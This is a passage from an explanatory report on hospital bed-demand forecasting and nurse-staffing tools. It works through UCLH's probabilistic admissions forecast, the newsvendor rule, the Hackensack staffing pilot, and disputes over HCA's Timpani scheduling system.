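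The first version (King and colleagues, 2022) sent its forecasts at 06:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 22:00. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the team was then working on separate estimates for different parts of the hospital. Those estimates are now in use. According to UCL Clinical Operational Research Unit's *4a. Specify requirements for emergency demand prediction*, bed managers receive a spreadsheet by email with rows for medical, surgical, cancer and blood, and children's beds. Patients whom doctors have already decided to admit appear separately as known demand. For everyone else, the spreadsheet gives the minimum number of beds the hospital will need with 90% and 70% probability.

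### The seven steps

King and colleagues illustrate the original calculation with a real forecast from 16:00 on 11 May 2021. It has seven steps:

1. The software retrieves the records of all adults now in the emergency department.
2. A model estimates each patient's probability of admission.
3. The software combines these probabilities into a distribution, which gives the chance that the hospital will eventually admit none of these patients, one of them, two, and so on.
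4. Using recent waiting times, it estimates how likely each patient is to reach a ward within the next four or eight hours.
5. It combines the new probabilities into a distribution of admissions within that period.
6. It estimates how many people who have not yet arrived will come in and need a bed before the period ends.
7. It adds the two groups together to give a distribution for total demand.

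In step 2, the software chooses one of its twelve models based on how long the patient has been in the department. After 70 minutes, for example, it uses the model trained on the first 60 minutes of past visits. When the researchers tried three models instead of twelve, the combined forecast matched actual admissions less closely.

Step 4 matters because some patients who need a bed will not need it tonight. Suppose the 74-year-old woman with shortness of breath has a 70% chance of admission, and 80% of similar admitted patients reach a ward within eight hours. Her chance of needing a bed in that period is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The software adjusts the timing estimate for when the patient arrived and how crowded the department was.

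There are no records to use for patients who have not arrived, so Step 6 relies on past numbers for the same time of day and season, with weekends separate from weekdays.

### A worked example

If four patients have a 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 chance of needing a bed within the period, the expected number of admissions is the sum of these probabilities, 1.9.

The sum does not show how far the actual number might fall from 1.9. A patient with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, a measure of spread, so an uncertain patient contributes more than one who is almost sure to stay or go. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of the total is

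0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.8 beds.

To get the full distribution, the software calculates the probability of every combination. The chance that none of the four patients needs a bed is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 2.5%. The chance that exactly one needs a bed is 28%, which is the sum of the probabilities for the four possible patients.

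Now suppose that, on average, one person who has yet to arrive will need a bed. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events, gives a 37% chance of no such patient, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. The expected total rises to 2.9 beds. For the hospital to need no beds at all, none of the four patients and no new arrival can need one, which has a probability of 0.025 × 0.37, or about 1%. Repeating this for every total gives the forecast:

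| Number of beds | Chance that the four patients need exactly this many | Chance that total demand is at most this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 12% |
| 2 | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% |
| 4 | 2% | 89% |
| 5 | 0% | 97% |

The UCLH spreadsheet summarises such a distribution by giving the minimum number of beds needed at a given probability. In this example, the chance of needing at least one bed is 99%, at least two 88%, and at least three 59%, so the minimum is one bed at 90% probability and two at 70%. A hospital that held only one bed would run short 88% of the time, though a hurried reader could mistake "one bed with 90% probability" for a safe number to hold. How many beds to hold depends on how much harm a shortage would do compared with leaving beds empty.

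The minimums also cannot be added together. The spreadsheet has separate columns for patients already in the department and those yet to arrive. In the example, the 70% minimum is one bed for the four current patients and zero for new arrivals, but two for both groups together. A bed manager who adds the columns will tend to underestimate demand, so the spreadsheet would be safer with a combined figure.

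UCL Clinical Operational Research Unit's *4c. Predict emergency demand* gives an example forecast of realistic size. At 22:00 on the chosen evening, 79 patients were in the department. The model's expected demand within eight hours was 8.0 medical beds for these patients and a further 2.1 for people yet to arrive. The 79 patients had a 90% probability of needing at least five beds between them and a 70% probability of needing at least seven.

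### Which errors cancel out

Suppose 40 patients each have a 30% chance of admission. The expected number of beds needed is 12. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 40 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 2.9 beds, so demand will be between about 6 and 18 beds on most days. Each patient's outcome is very uncertain, but unexpected admissions partly offset unexpected discharges.

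Errors in the probabilities can also cancel out. If the true risks of two patients are 20% and 40% but the model gives both 30%, the expected total is still correct. The bed manager's forecast would be almost unaffected, but a physician deciding whether to send either patient home would have a misleading figure.

This depends on the patients' outcomes being independent, an assumption that PyPI's *patientflow* page states openly for the current UCLH software. In a real department, one cautious senior doctor may admit more of the borderline patients all evening, or a broken scanner may delay everyone who needs a scan. Outcomes then tend to go the same way on the same day. With a correlation of only 0.05 between each pair of patients, the variance becomes

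40 × 0.21 × (1 + 39 × 0.05) = 24.8

and the standard deviation rises to about 5.0 beds. The expected number is still 12, but demand could now plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. A forecast that assumes independence would give a range that is much too narrow, even if every patient's probability were perfectly calibrated. To detect this, a hospital has to check the distribution as well as the average. For example, actual demand should fall in the highest tenth of the forecast range about 10% of the time.

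A systematic error grows in proportion to the number of patients. If the model overestimates every patient's risk by 5 percentage points, the forecast for 40 patients is 2 beds too high every day. With 160 patients at the same 30% risk, the forecast is 8 beds too high, while the ordinary spread from independent outcomes only doubles, to 5.8 beds.

Such errors can come from a routine choice in building the model. Most emergency patients go home, so developers often train on equal numbers of admitted and discharged patients to help the model tell them apart. If the real admission rate is 20%, this makes admission look far more common than it is, and a patient with a true risk of 20% may get a prediction of 50%. For 40 such patients, the forecast would be 20 beds instead of 8. UCL Clinical Operational Research Unit's *2c. Evaluate models trained on patient-level snapshots* shows that balancing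 data from real visits improved the separation between the two groups but made calibration much worse. The developers corrected this by adjusting the probabilities to a later set of visits with the normal admission rate.

Reviewing scores one at a time is unlikely to reveal a systematic error, here or on a ward, but comparing forecasts with actual admissions reveals it fairly quickly. With a standard deviation of 2.9 beds, the average error over 30 days should usually be within about 1 bed of zero if the forecast has no systematic error, so an average error of 2 beds would stand out within a month. If patients' outcomes were correlated, the hospital would need more days to be confident.

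Reviewing individual scores also takes a lot of time. At one minute per patient, checking 40 scores four times a day would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Changing one patient's probability from 30% to 90% moves the forecast by only 0.6 of a bed. That change may be worthwhile when a doctor has just decided to admit the patient, and UCLH captures that decision by counting these patients as known demand. For other patients, the hospital would do better to spend the time monitoring calibration.

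### How accurate the London forecast was

The main published results date from 2019 to 2021. King and colleagues compared the forecast with the hospital's existing method for the eight hours after 16:00 on the 97 days before the pandemic. The AUROC of the patient models ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 in that period. The forecast was too high or too low by an average of 4.0 admissions, compared with 6.5 for the existing method. As a share of actual admissions, the errors were 17% and 32%.

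The hospital's existing method took the average number of daily admissions over the past six weeks and subtracted the number already admitted by 16:00. If the average was 40 and the hospital had admitted 25 patients, the method predicted 15 more by midnight. This is a weak baseline, because a busy morning lowers the prediction for the evening even when the department is still full. But the hospital was using it, so beating it was a practical improvement. The researchers chose 16:00 for the comparison because the old method predicts only up to midnight, so the other forecast times have no similar comparison.

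The forecast was close to the actual numbers when the researchers ignored timing (step 3), but somewhat too low over eight hours once they added it (step 5). This suggests that patients reached the wards faster than the model predicted. Because the calculation has separate steps, the researchers could locate the problem without rebuilding everything.

The pandemic then changed both the patients and how quickly the hospital admitted them. This is an example of drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions differ from those in the training data. The researchers responded by basing the waiting times on only the most recent six weeks. In late 2020, the hospital also introduced Same Day Emergency Care, a service that treats some patients without admitting them. A model trained on earlier visits would probably have predicted admission for many patients who now went home, and these errors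 would all have inflated the bed forecast. For the live tool, the team retrained the models on visits from November 2020 onwards and updated the waiting times every night.

Even after the repair to the waiting times, the model was only slightly more accurate than the old method on pandemic data. Its average error was 4.2 admissions (30% of actual admissions), compared with 4.9 (33%) for the old method. A short training period helps a model adapt to change, but it leaves fewer visits to learn from and may miss seasonal patterns. King and colleagues would have preferred more than a full year of data, though the two years they had were very different. They also planned to warn users when accuracy fell, which the published version did not do. Without a warning, a bed manager can't tell that a forecast has become less reliable until the hospital runs short of beds or holds too many.

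The study did not show that the forecast shortened waits or improved care. King and colleagues say the forecast's benefits are hard to separate from those of other changes in the hospital. A better forecast can't add beds, and overcrowding often begins on the wards, where patients who are ready to leave wait for care elsewhere.

### The current software and its use

In *patientflow* (December 2025), King, Gillham and colleagues presented a general version of the software that other hospitals can adapt. Its page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, still describes it as an alpha, or early, release. The page warns that the individual predictions "cannot and should not be used" to influence clinicians, because the predictions depend on what those clinicians have entered. It also rules out using the package to automate bed management.

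At the bed managers' request, the forecast now assumes that the emergency department meets its waiting-time targets, for example that 80% of patients leave within four hours of arriving. It therefore estimates how many beds the hospital would need if care ran on time, which may be more than the number of patients it will actually admit. The assumption is useful because, when bed shortages cause long waits, a forecast that includes those delays will underestimate the number of beds needed, and the delays will continue.

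Using waiting times instead of targets can change the forecast considerably. *4c. Predict emergency demand* also gives a forecast based on waiting times for the evening with 79 patients. The minimum number of medical beds falls from seven to three at 70% probability, and from five to two at 90%. The waiting times in this demonstration average 12 hours and appear to be artificial, so the gap shows how sensitive the forecast is to timing and doesn't measure actual delays at UCLH.

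A forecast that assumes the targets are met is harder to check. If the hospital admits fewer patients than predicted, the model may have been wrong or the department may have been slow. UCL Clinical Operational Research Unit's *4c. Evaluate predictions of emergency demand* avoids this problem by testing the forecast's two parts separately. It compares the forecast for patients already in the department with how many of them the hospital admitted, however long that took, and the forecast for new patients with how many arrived.

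The errors in these tests depended on the time of day. In UCL Clinical Operational Research Unit's *3b. Evaluate group snapshots*, the average error for patients already in the department rose from 1.5 beds at 06:00 to 3.1 at 22:00, when the forecast was consistently too low. This bias matters because the late-evening forecast guides the plan for the night. The live tool uses more data and extra information, so its errors may be smaller. The patient models are the more likely source of the bias at 22:00. *2c. Evaluate models trained on patient-level snapshots* found that they tended to underestimate admissions of older people, especially at 22:00 and 06:00. King suspects that the bias arises when the software combines the individual probabilities, and says that the cause needs more work, but adding probabilities cannot introduce bias because the expected total is their sum.

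Reports of how the tool works in practice come mainly from people involved with it. In Computer Weekly's *UCLH uses machine learning to cope with emergency beds demand*, the operations manager Craig Wood says the tool has helped staff free up beds in specific areas. Convenzis' *Speaker profiles* describes daily use at UCLH and work with other hospitals in the UK and Sweden. The package's developers credit a colleague with piloting it at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg. Continued use suggests bed managers find the forecasts helpful. Measuring the benefit would require comparing waits, cancelled operations or patients on unsuitable wards with and without the tool.

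### Whether a nurse's judgement improves the prediction

If nurses who have just seen a patient can predict admission better than a model, a hospital could improve its forecast by asking them. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nurses predict better at six hospitals in the Mount Sinai system in New York. In September and October 2024, triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival and decide how urgent they are, predicted, yes or no, whether each adult would be admitted. The researchers compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with the predictions of a model trained on visits from 2019 to 2023. The model used information available at triage, including age, vital signs, medical history and the nurse's notes.

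The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the model when the researchers counted a probability of 30% or more as a prediction of admission. The model identified 70.8% of the patients who were later admitted, while the nurses identified 64.8%. High overall accuracy was easy to reach because about 81% of patients went home. Predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been almost as accurate as the nurses' predictions, but would have forecast no demand for beds.

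The totals are more useful for planning:

| Method | Predicted admissions | Difference from the actual 9,123 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who answered "yes" | About 11,350 | 24% too many |
| Model probability of 30% or more | 10,650 | 17% too many |
| Model probability of 50% or more | 5,367 | 41% too few |

The same model predicts far too many or far too few admissions depending on the cut-off. Adding up the probabilities, as UCLH does, avoids this problem if they are well calibrated. Nover and colleagues reported how well the model classified patients but not its calibration, so their results do not show how accurate a bed forecast based on the model would be.

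Adding the nurses' answers did not improve accuracy. When the researchers counted each answer as a vote alongside the model's prediction at the 50% cut-off, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.7% for the model alone. The model already used the nurses' notes and their urgency rating, which was one of its strongest individual predictors. The study shows only that a further yes or no, combined in this simple way, added no useful information.

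A nurse's confidence might add more. Nover and colleagues cite work by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses were less accurate overall than a simple scoring system but more accurate when they felt sure. A hospital could ask nurses for a percentage instead of a yes or no and let the model learn how much weight to give that estimate.

An older study from Porto Alegre in Brazil shows why human predictions also need checking for systematic error. *Man vs. machine* (Lucini, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) compared how well four emergency physicians and a model predicted admission from the first medical notes of 230 patients. Their AUROCs were similar, at 0.76 for the experienced physicians, 0.82 for the less experienced ones and 0.80 for the model. But the reported error rates imply that the experienced physicians predicted about 133 admissions and the model about 112, while the hospital actually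 admitted 110 patients. Part of the physicians' excess came from the study's rule that a disagreement between two of them counted as an admission, but Lucini and colleagues also suggest that doctors lean towards admission when in doubt. That caution can protect an individual patient, but it makes a bed forecast too high.

Neither study tested a forecast in daily use. The Brazilian physicians read old notes in quiet conditions, and the New York researchers did not measure bed use, staffing or costs. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* says advance notice may reduce overcrowding. The effect depends on what staff can do with the extra hours.

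## How a forecast becomes beds and staff

A bed manager who has a forecast still has to decide how many beds to hold. The standard method, which operations researchers call the newsvendor rule, is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

### The newsvendor rule

Let S be the cost of being one bed short and I the cost of one idle bed. The bed manager should hold the smallest number of beds whose chance of being enough is at least

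S / (S + I)

Each extra bed saves S if a patient needs it and wastes I if nobody does. It is worth holding if the chance that someone needs it, multiplied by S, is greater than the chance that it stands empty, multiplied by I.

The earlier forecast covered four patients in the emergency department, plus an average of one yet to arrive. Suppose being a bed short is four times as bad as having an idle bed. Three beds have a 71% chance of being enough, so the hospital would need a fourth 29% of the time. The expected benefit of the fourth bed is 0.29 × 4, or about 1.2, and the expected waste is 0.71 × 1, or about 0.7, so the manager should hold it. The hospital would need a fifth bed only 11% of the time. Its expected benefit is about 0.4 and its expected waste about 0.9, so the manager should stop at four.

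| Cost of one bed short : one idle bed | Required chance of having enough | Beds to hold | Chance of running short | Average number of idle beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 3 | 29% | 0.5 |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | 4 | 11% | 1.2 |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 5 | 3% | 2.1 |

At a ratio of 9 to 1, the target is 90%, so four beds narrowly miss it with an 89% chance of being enough. The formula has the same structure as the clinician's action threshold, with the costs of a shortage and an idle bed in place of a treatment's benefit and harm. Unlike a physician, who can adjust the threshold for each patient, the bed manager has to choose one ratio for all incoming patients.

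A forecast with too narrow a range leads the manager to hold too few beds at the higher ratios, even if its average is right. In the earlier example of 40 patients, a hospital with a ratio of 9 to 1 should hold 16 beds if the patients' outcomes are independent, but 18 or 19 if they are slightly correlated. If the hospital wrongly assumed independence, it would run short nearly one time in five.

The formula also assumes that each missing bed does the same harm. But the first patient without a bed may wait an extra hour in a cubicle, while the tenth may spend the night in a corridor. A hospital can allow for this by giving each further missing bed a higher penalty and comparing the expected total penalty for each number of beds.

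### Who sets the ratio

The ratio of S to I is a judgement about harm to patients, and past admissions data cannot supply it. A hospital that has never written down a ratio still acts on one, and anyone with the forecasts can work it out from the number of beds the hospital holds. A bed manager who regularly holds three beds against the forecast above is acting as though a missing bed is between 0.7 and 2.4 times as bad as an idle one. Holding four implies a ratio between 2.4 and 8.4. A manager who held one bed, having misread the London spreadsheet's 90% minimum as a safe number, would be treating an idle bed as at least seven times as bad as a patient without one, which few bed managers would agree to if asked.

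The people who could set the ratio tend to see only one side of it. Finance staff see the cost of an empty bed, emergency physicians see waiting patients, and surgeons see cancelled operations. It would be sensible for senior clinicians and managers to agree on a ratio in advance, so that the bed manager doesn't have to choose one alone at night. They could start by calculating the ratio the hospital has been using for the past few months, which may differ from what they expect.

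### Two chances to set staffing

The same rule applies to nurses, except that the hospital can staff a shift in two stages. It sets a base schedule weeks ahead, when it knows little about demand. Shortly before the shift, when it knows more, it can call in surge staff, usually for higher pay.

Suppose a scheduled nurse costs $60 an hour and a surge nurse costs $90, and that the hospital learns the exact demand before the shift and can always find a surge nurse. Scheduling one nurse too few then costs an extra $30 an hour, while scheduling one too many wastes $60. To minimize expected cost, the base schedule needs to cover demand on only 30/(30 + 60), or one third, of shifts.

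Suppose that half of the calls for a surge nurse fail, and that the hospital values the harm from an hour without a needed nurse at $300. A failed call then costs $240, after subtracting the $60 the hospital didn't spend. Since a successful call costs $30, the average cost of being one nurse short rises to $135, and the base schedule should now be enough on 69% of shifts. These prices are invented, but the example shows why a lean base schedule is reasonable only where surge staff are easy to find.

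### The Hackensack pilot

*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this two-stage approach at Hackensack University Medical Center in New Jersey, whose adult emergency department has about 90,000 visits a year. The hospital set the base schedule six weeks ahead using a model that predicted patient numbers from information such as the day of the week and the time of day. A second model, run the day before each shift, also used recent information such as how full the department was and the weather forecast.

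For 57 days in May and June 2022, nurse leaders called in surge staff in their usual way. For the next 69 days, until 4 September, they received an email before noon with the next day's forecast and the recommended number of nurses. If the recommendation was higher than the planned number, they offered extra pay to nurses willing to come in. The recommendation was never lower, so the email could not lead them to send nurses home. Each time, the leaders used links in the email to report whether they had followed the recommendation and, if not, why.

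The day-ahead model was only slightly more accurate than the one the hospital used weeks ahead, with an average error of 12.1% of patient numbers compared with 13.4%. More complex machine learning methods did no better than the simple regression behind the day-ahead forecast. Surge staffing followed a weekly cycle, which suggested to Hu and colleagues that the hospital could move some of it into the base schedule.

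In the results, "nursing hours per hour" means the average number of nurses on duty, and "boarding" means the time admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a ward bed.

| Measure | Before | During the pilot | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base nursing hours per hour | 11.10 | 11.09 | No |
| Surge nursing hours per hour | 10.01 | 7.51 | Yes |
| Waiting time | 0.49 hours | 0.55 hours | Yes |
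| Treatment time | 4.75 hours | 4.93 hours | No |
| Boarding time | 4.70 hours | 4.25 hours | No |
| Total length of stay | 9.55 hours | 9.14 hours | No |
| Patients who left without being seen | 0.10% | 0.11% | No |

Nurse staffing cost $162 less per hour during the pilot, after adjustment for the time of the week, the number of patients, waiting times and other factors. Hu and colleagues calculate that this would save $1.4 million over a year. They conclude that the framework cut costs without harming throughput. Patients waited slightly longer, by three to four minutes on average, but the other measures of throughput did not change significantly.

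The before-and-after comparison covers a single department over about four months, none of them in winter. The adjustment is also hard to interpret because it holds waiting time and length of stay constant, and staffing affects both.

### How much of the saving came from the tool

The leaders seldom followed the recommendations. For the 7 am to 7 pm shifts, they reported doing so on 12 of the 69 days (17.4%). On 28 days (40.6%), they could not find enough nurses, which differs from a usual override because they had not decided that the recommendation was wrong. Another common reason was that they expected a busier day and overrode the tool by calling in more nurses than it recommended. Hu and colleagues do not report whether those days were busier, so the pilot can't show whether the leaders' judgement improved on the forecast.

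On average, the department had 3.5 fewer nurses than the tool recommended. Base and surge staff together came to 18.6 nurses at any time, so the tool must have recommended about 22.1 on average. The department had 21.1 before the pilot. If the leaders had followed every recommendation, staffing would have risen by about one nurse instead of falling by 2.5, and costs would probably have risen too.

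Dividing the $162 saving by the 2.5 missing nurses gives about $65 per nurse per hour, which is a plausible hourly cost, so the fall in staffing could account for the entire saving. The department also employed fewer nurses, down from 60 to 53, and the share of nursing hours worked by travel nurses, who take short contracts and usually cost more, fell from 27% to 19%. A shrinking workforce could have both reduced the wage bill and left the leaders with nobody to call in.

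The day-ahead forecast may have had little to do with the total. The tool's base schedule works out to an average of 21.6 nurses, about twice the 11.1 recorded as base staff in the payroll. Many of the hours recorded as surge therefore probably filled places in the base schedule. On these figures, the day-ahead forecast raised the average recommendation by only about half a nurse.

The best evidence for the tool is that staffing matched the number of patients more closely. The department aimed for one nurse to four patients, so Hu and colleagues multiplied the number of nurses by four and compared the result with the number of patients each hour, counting a boarding patient as a third of a patient. The average squared difference fell by 34%. But the department already appears to have had more nurses than this ratio required. About 245 patients arrived each day and spent an average of 5.2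 hours waiting and in treatment, which makes about 53 patients at a time. Even if every one of them had gone on to board, the weighted total would be about 70, which requires 17 or 18 nurses. The department had 21, so removing nurses by any method would probably have brought staffing closer to the number of patients.

Waits were longer when fewer nurses were on shift than recommended. Each missing nurse added about two minutes to a patient's wait, and a shortfall of more than 20% added a further 2.3 minutes. The model behind these estimates explained less than 8% of the variation in waiting times. The estimates also do not show that the recommended level was right, since an extra nurse would probably shorten waits however the level was chosen.

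The pilot shows that a busy department can run a daily staffing forecast for ten weeks and have its leaders give a reason every time they depart from it. The pilot is weak evidence that the forecast saved money. A hospital could test for savings by randomly assigning each week to either the forecast or its usual method, while keeping the pay offer and the pool of surge nurses the same. Hu and colleagues suggest offering more pay for shorter notice, which might address the problem the leaders reported most often.

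### Timpani and the authority to change a schedule

Nurse leaders at Hackensack decided for themselves whether to act on the email. In 2023, HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, began using Timpani, a scheduling system it developed with the data company Palantir. HCA and its nurses disagree about whether anyone in the hospital can change the system's output.

According to HCA Healthcare, Timpani combines a forecast of patient demand with nurses' skills, preferences and scheduling rules to generate a schedule, which a manager then reviews. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* reports HCA's claim that this cut the time spent preparing schedules from 10–20 hours a month to one. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) quotes a director of medical and surgical services in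 Tennessee who promised her staff she would check the schedules for errors. She says the time saved lets her talk to staff and help with patients.

Nurses give a different account in *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy. (This Park is Tina Park, not the Park of Park and Newbold.) The report opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override the schedule. In El Financiero's summary of the research, *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the real nurses described having to work six shifts in a row, being scheduled on days they had asked to have off and, in one case, a badly understaffed shift in intensive care. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his hospital could change a published schedule. He said that a team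 in Nashville, where HCA has its headquarters, controlled it and that staff could reach the team only through the app.

HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patient care requires it. Both accounts could be true, because a company's rules may give local managers this authority while some of them don't know about it, lack the staff to use it, or fear criticism for using it. Even if a manager in Nashville approves every schedule, which puts a human in the loop, that manager may know nothing about the ward. HCA could largely settle the question by publishing how many schedules local leaders changed at each hospital, how long the changes took, and how many requests for changes it refused.

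There is little good evidence on how common the complaints are. Wells and Park held eight focus groups between April and June 2026 with 16 registered nurses from six states, followed by a workshop with about 60. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against the way hospitals use AI. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how often such experiences occur, and HCA objects that 16 union members are no basis for judging a system it uses in more than 130 hospitals. But a few detailed accounts are enough to show that a problem can occur, and a single hospital with no working override is enough to show that HCA's rule is not always followed on the ward.

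The union's surveys are larger but are also weak evidence of how often problems occur. Wells and Park cite one from 2024, which the union announced with the finding that AI "degrades and undermines patient safety". The union was already critical of the technology, and nurses with a complaint are more likely to answer such a survey, so its percentages cannot be generalized to all nurses. The same applies to a more recent survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports the union's finding that the software made shifts more likely to be understaffed or to have the wrong mix of skills. An emergency nurse in Sarasota told the station that her department now starts with fewer staff, and that agency nurses work partial shifts at quiet times while busy hours have gaps. Palantir has called the union's claims baseless and says its software gets patients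 into beds faster and prevents deaths.

Both sides also have money at stake. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that the union was about to bargain over contracts at 18 of the 20 HCA facilities where it represents nurses.

HCA's most favourable figure measures how often nurses get the schedules they request, not whether they have enough colleagues on shift, which is the concern the nurses raise. El Financiero reports the company's claim that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences. HCA's own 2025 article says that the software met 98% of requests for particular days off, and MEDITECH's *Dr. Michael Schlosser, MD*, a profile on a software supplier's website, gives the same percentage for the first nine hospitals. A nurse can get every requested day off and still work with too few colleagues on the remaining days.

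The accounts also differ on what the software is meant to achieve. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* lists expected demand, skills and preferences, while the MEDITECH profile describes a schedule that balances costs, demand and staff requests. If cost is part of the calculation, then HCA has chosen some version of the ratio between S and I, and the nurses have good reason to ask what that ratio is and who approved it.

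### Who judges the workload

Part of this dispute is about how much nursing care a patient needs, which nurses call acuity. Two patients may each occupy one bed, but one may need a nurse every four hours and the other every ten minutes. A forecast of patient numbers, such as the one at Hackensack, does not capture this difference. Some hospitals use software to calculate acuity from the patient's record and then set staffing accordingly.

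Tone Madison describes a 2024 article in the union's magazine that claimed such software often misjudges how ill patients are and so leaves wards short of nurses. In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, an intensive care nurse says the score his hospital introduced had no upper limit and no categories such as low, medium or high need, and that staff did not understand how it worked. Nurses could no longer point to a score to argue that a patient was too sick to share a nurse with others. This is one nurse's experience, but it shows that nurses need to know what a given workload score should mean for staffing before they can contest it.

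A small poll suggests many nurses are reluctant to contest such scores. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that Black Book Research surveyed 202 nurses in August 2026, of whom 59% used AI staffing or acuity tools. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 56% said managers treat its output as objective even when it lacks context. The question about overriding covered AI in general, so the answers may be about clinical alerts as much as staffing tools.

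Hospitals can reasonably counter that nurses on a busy ward have an interest in getting more colleagues, that each nurse sees only her own ward, and that a coordinator who granted every request would quickly run out of staff. The union's preferred solution is a legal minimum ratio of nurses to patients. Mills Rodrigo reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that the union cites research linking lower patient-to-nurse ratios to lower mortality and less burnout. A minimum prevents a scheduling system from cutting staff below a set level to save money, but it doesn't show which ward most needs an extra nurse on a given night. To decide that, the hospital needs some measure of workload. It could test both the software's and the nurses' estimates by recording them before a shift and comparing them afterwards with overtime, late medicines and missed observations.

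### A charge nurse who accepts or rejects each assignment

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) infusion centres, where patients receive chemotherapy and other drugs through a drip, software from the company LeanTaaS suggests which nurse should take each patient. The charge nurse can ask for a full day's assignments or only for the next patient, and can accept or reject each suggestion.

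According to TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers*, a hospital's infusion centres had used LeanTaaS scheduling software for about ten years to spread patients through the day and avoid a rush around noon. Some nurses still had much heavier workloads than others. Staff asked for a tool that would display each patient's acuity, but the nursing director, Marisa Quinn, found none with good evidence behind it. She said the patient who looks easiest beforehand often needs the most work. The hospital instead worked with LeanTaaS on a tool that balances assignments as the day goes on.

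If a patient reacts badly to an infusion, the charge nurse can reject the software's next suggestion and send a colleague to help. She knows about the reaction before the software has data on it, and her decision takes effect at once. Her review therefore adds information, unlike that of a distant manager who has only the schedule the software already uses.

Quinn reports that 75% of nurses said their assignments were better paced afterwards, and that workload balance and productivity improved. She says the aim was to reduce burnout, not to save money. These results come from the department's director, who helped develop the tool, and from surveys before and after its introduction, with no comparison group. Charge nurses accept most of the suggestions, which may be because the suggestions are good or because busy nurses find it easier to agree.

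The tool also has a much easier task than Timpani because infusion centres know most of their patients in advance and close at night. The software divides patients among nurses already at work, so the charge nurse can correct an unfair assignment but cannot use the software to get another nurse. The number of nurses is set earlier, so a hospital could keep a charge nurse in the loop for every assignment without giving her a say in how many nurses are scheduled.

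### What a staffing target leaves out

Park and Newbold address that earlier decision, arguing that a staffing system can meet all of its recorded targets while care that nobody records gets worse. Suppose a hospital sets software to reduce the cost of evening staff while keeping waiting times and other indicators within an agreed range. The software may do this and still harm patients whose decline does not show up in those indicators in time.

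Hospitals do not record much of the work that protects such patients. A nurse may notice in passing that another nurse's patient looks pale, or warn the evening shift that a family is worried. If software takes over recorded tasks, such as documentation, the measured workload falls and the hospital may remove a nurse. The remaining nurses then have less time for the unrecorded work and are slower to notice when a patient is getting worse.

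Park and Newbold use the Hackensack study, which they describe as careful and transparent, as an illustration. Its main result was a lower staffing cost, with throughput as the constraint. Hu and colleagues measured how long patients waited and stayed but not medication errors, missed observations or deaths, so the study can't show whether these changed. They warn that short-notice shifts could increase nurses' stress and the risk of errors.

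The newsvendor rule has the same weakness, because any harm that the hospital does not record is likely to count as zero when someone estimates S. If the true ratio is 9 to 1 but the hospital's figures capture only half the harm of a shortage, the hospital will use 4.5 to 1. In the earlier example, it would then hold four beds instead of five and run short 11% of the time instead of 3%, and checking the calculation would not reveal the error.

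A ward can also meet a minimum ratio of nurses to beds and still have too few nurses for its patients. Park and Newbold cite a survey of 122 acute hospitals in the United Kingdom in which 81.9% of wards met the recommended daytime ratio. Together, the hospitals were still 4,128 hours short of the 35,698 hours of direct nursing their patients needed, a gap of about 12%.

Park and Newbold also set out where their argument may be wrong. They take most seriously an objection from Linda Aiken, a leading researcher on nurse staffing, who said in 2018 that she could not name a technology that had saved nurses time. If new software also creates more work, hospitals will have little scope to replace nurses with it. Park and Newbold answer that newer systems, unlike earlier technologies, can act without a person operating them, but they accept that this difference may not be enough. They also note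 that most clinical AI is still narrow and supervised, and that software may detect a patient's decline sooner than an overstretched nurse would.

These objections weaken the claim that software will replace nurses more than they weaken the point about targets. A hospital that tracks only cost and waiting times can cut staff too far even if it plans with a spreadsheet. Park and Newbold propose a simple check, in which the hospital measures how long nurses spend on each task before and after the software goes live, and reports missed care alongside workload. If the measured workload falls and missed care does not rise, their concern was misplaced for that ward. The hospital has to take the first measurement before the software goes live because nobody can reconstruct it later.

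## When a planning tool changes one patient's care

Planning tools that forecast bed demand or set staffing levels affect patients as a group. Others score and rank individual patients, and staff use the ranking to decide who gets a bed, extra nursing or a better appointment. The hospital sets a cutoff, often where its places run out. If a programme has 30 places, the patient ranked 31st does not get one, even if their score is almost identical to that of the patient ranked 30th.

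This kind of cutoff differs from a clinician's action threshold, which depends on the benefit and harm to one patient. The cutoff moves when the hospital adds a place or other patients' scores change, even if nothing about the patient has changed.

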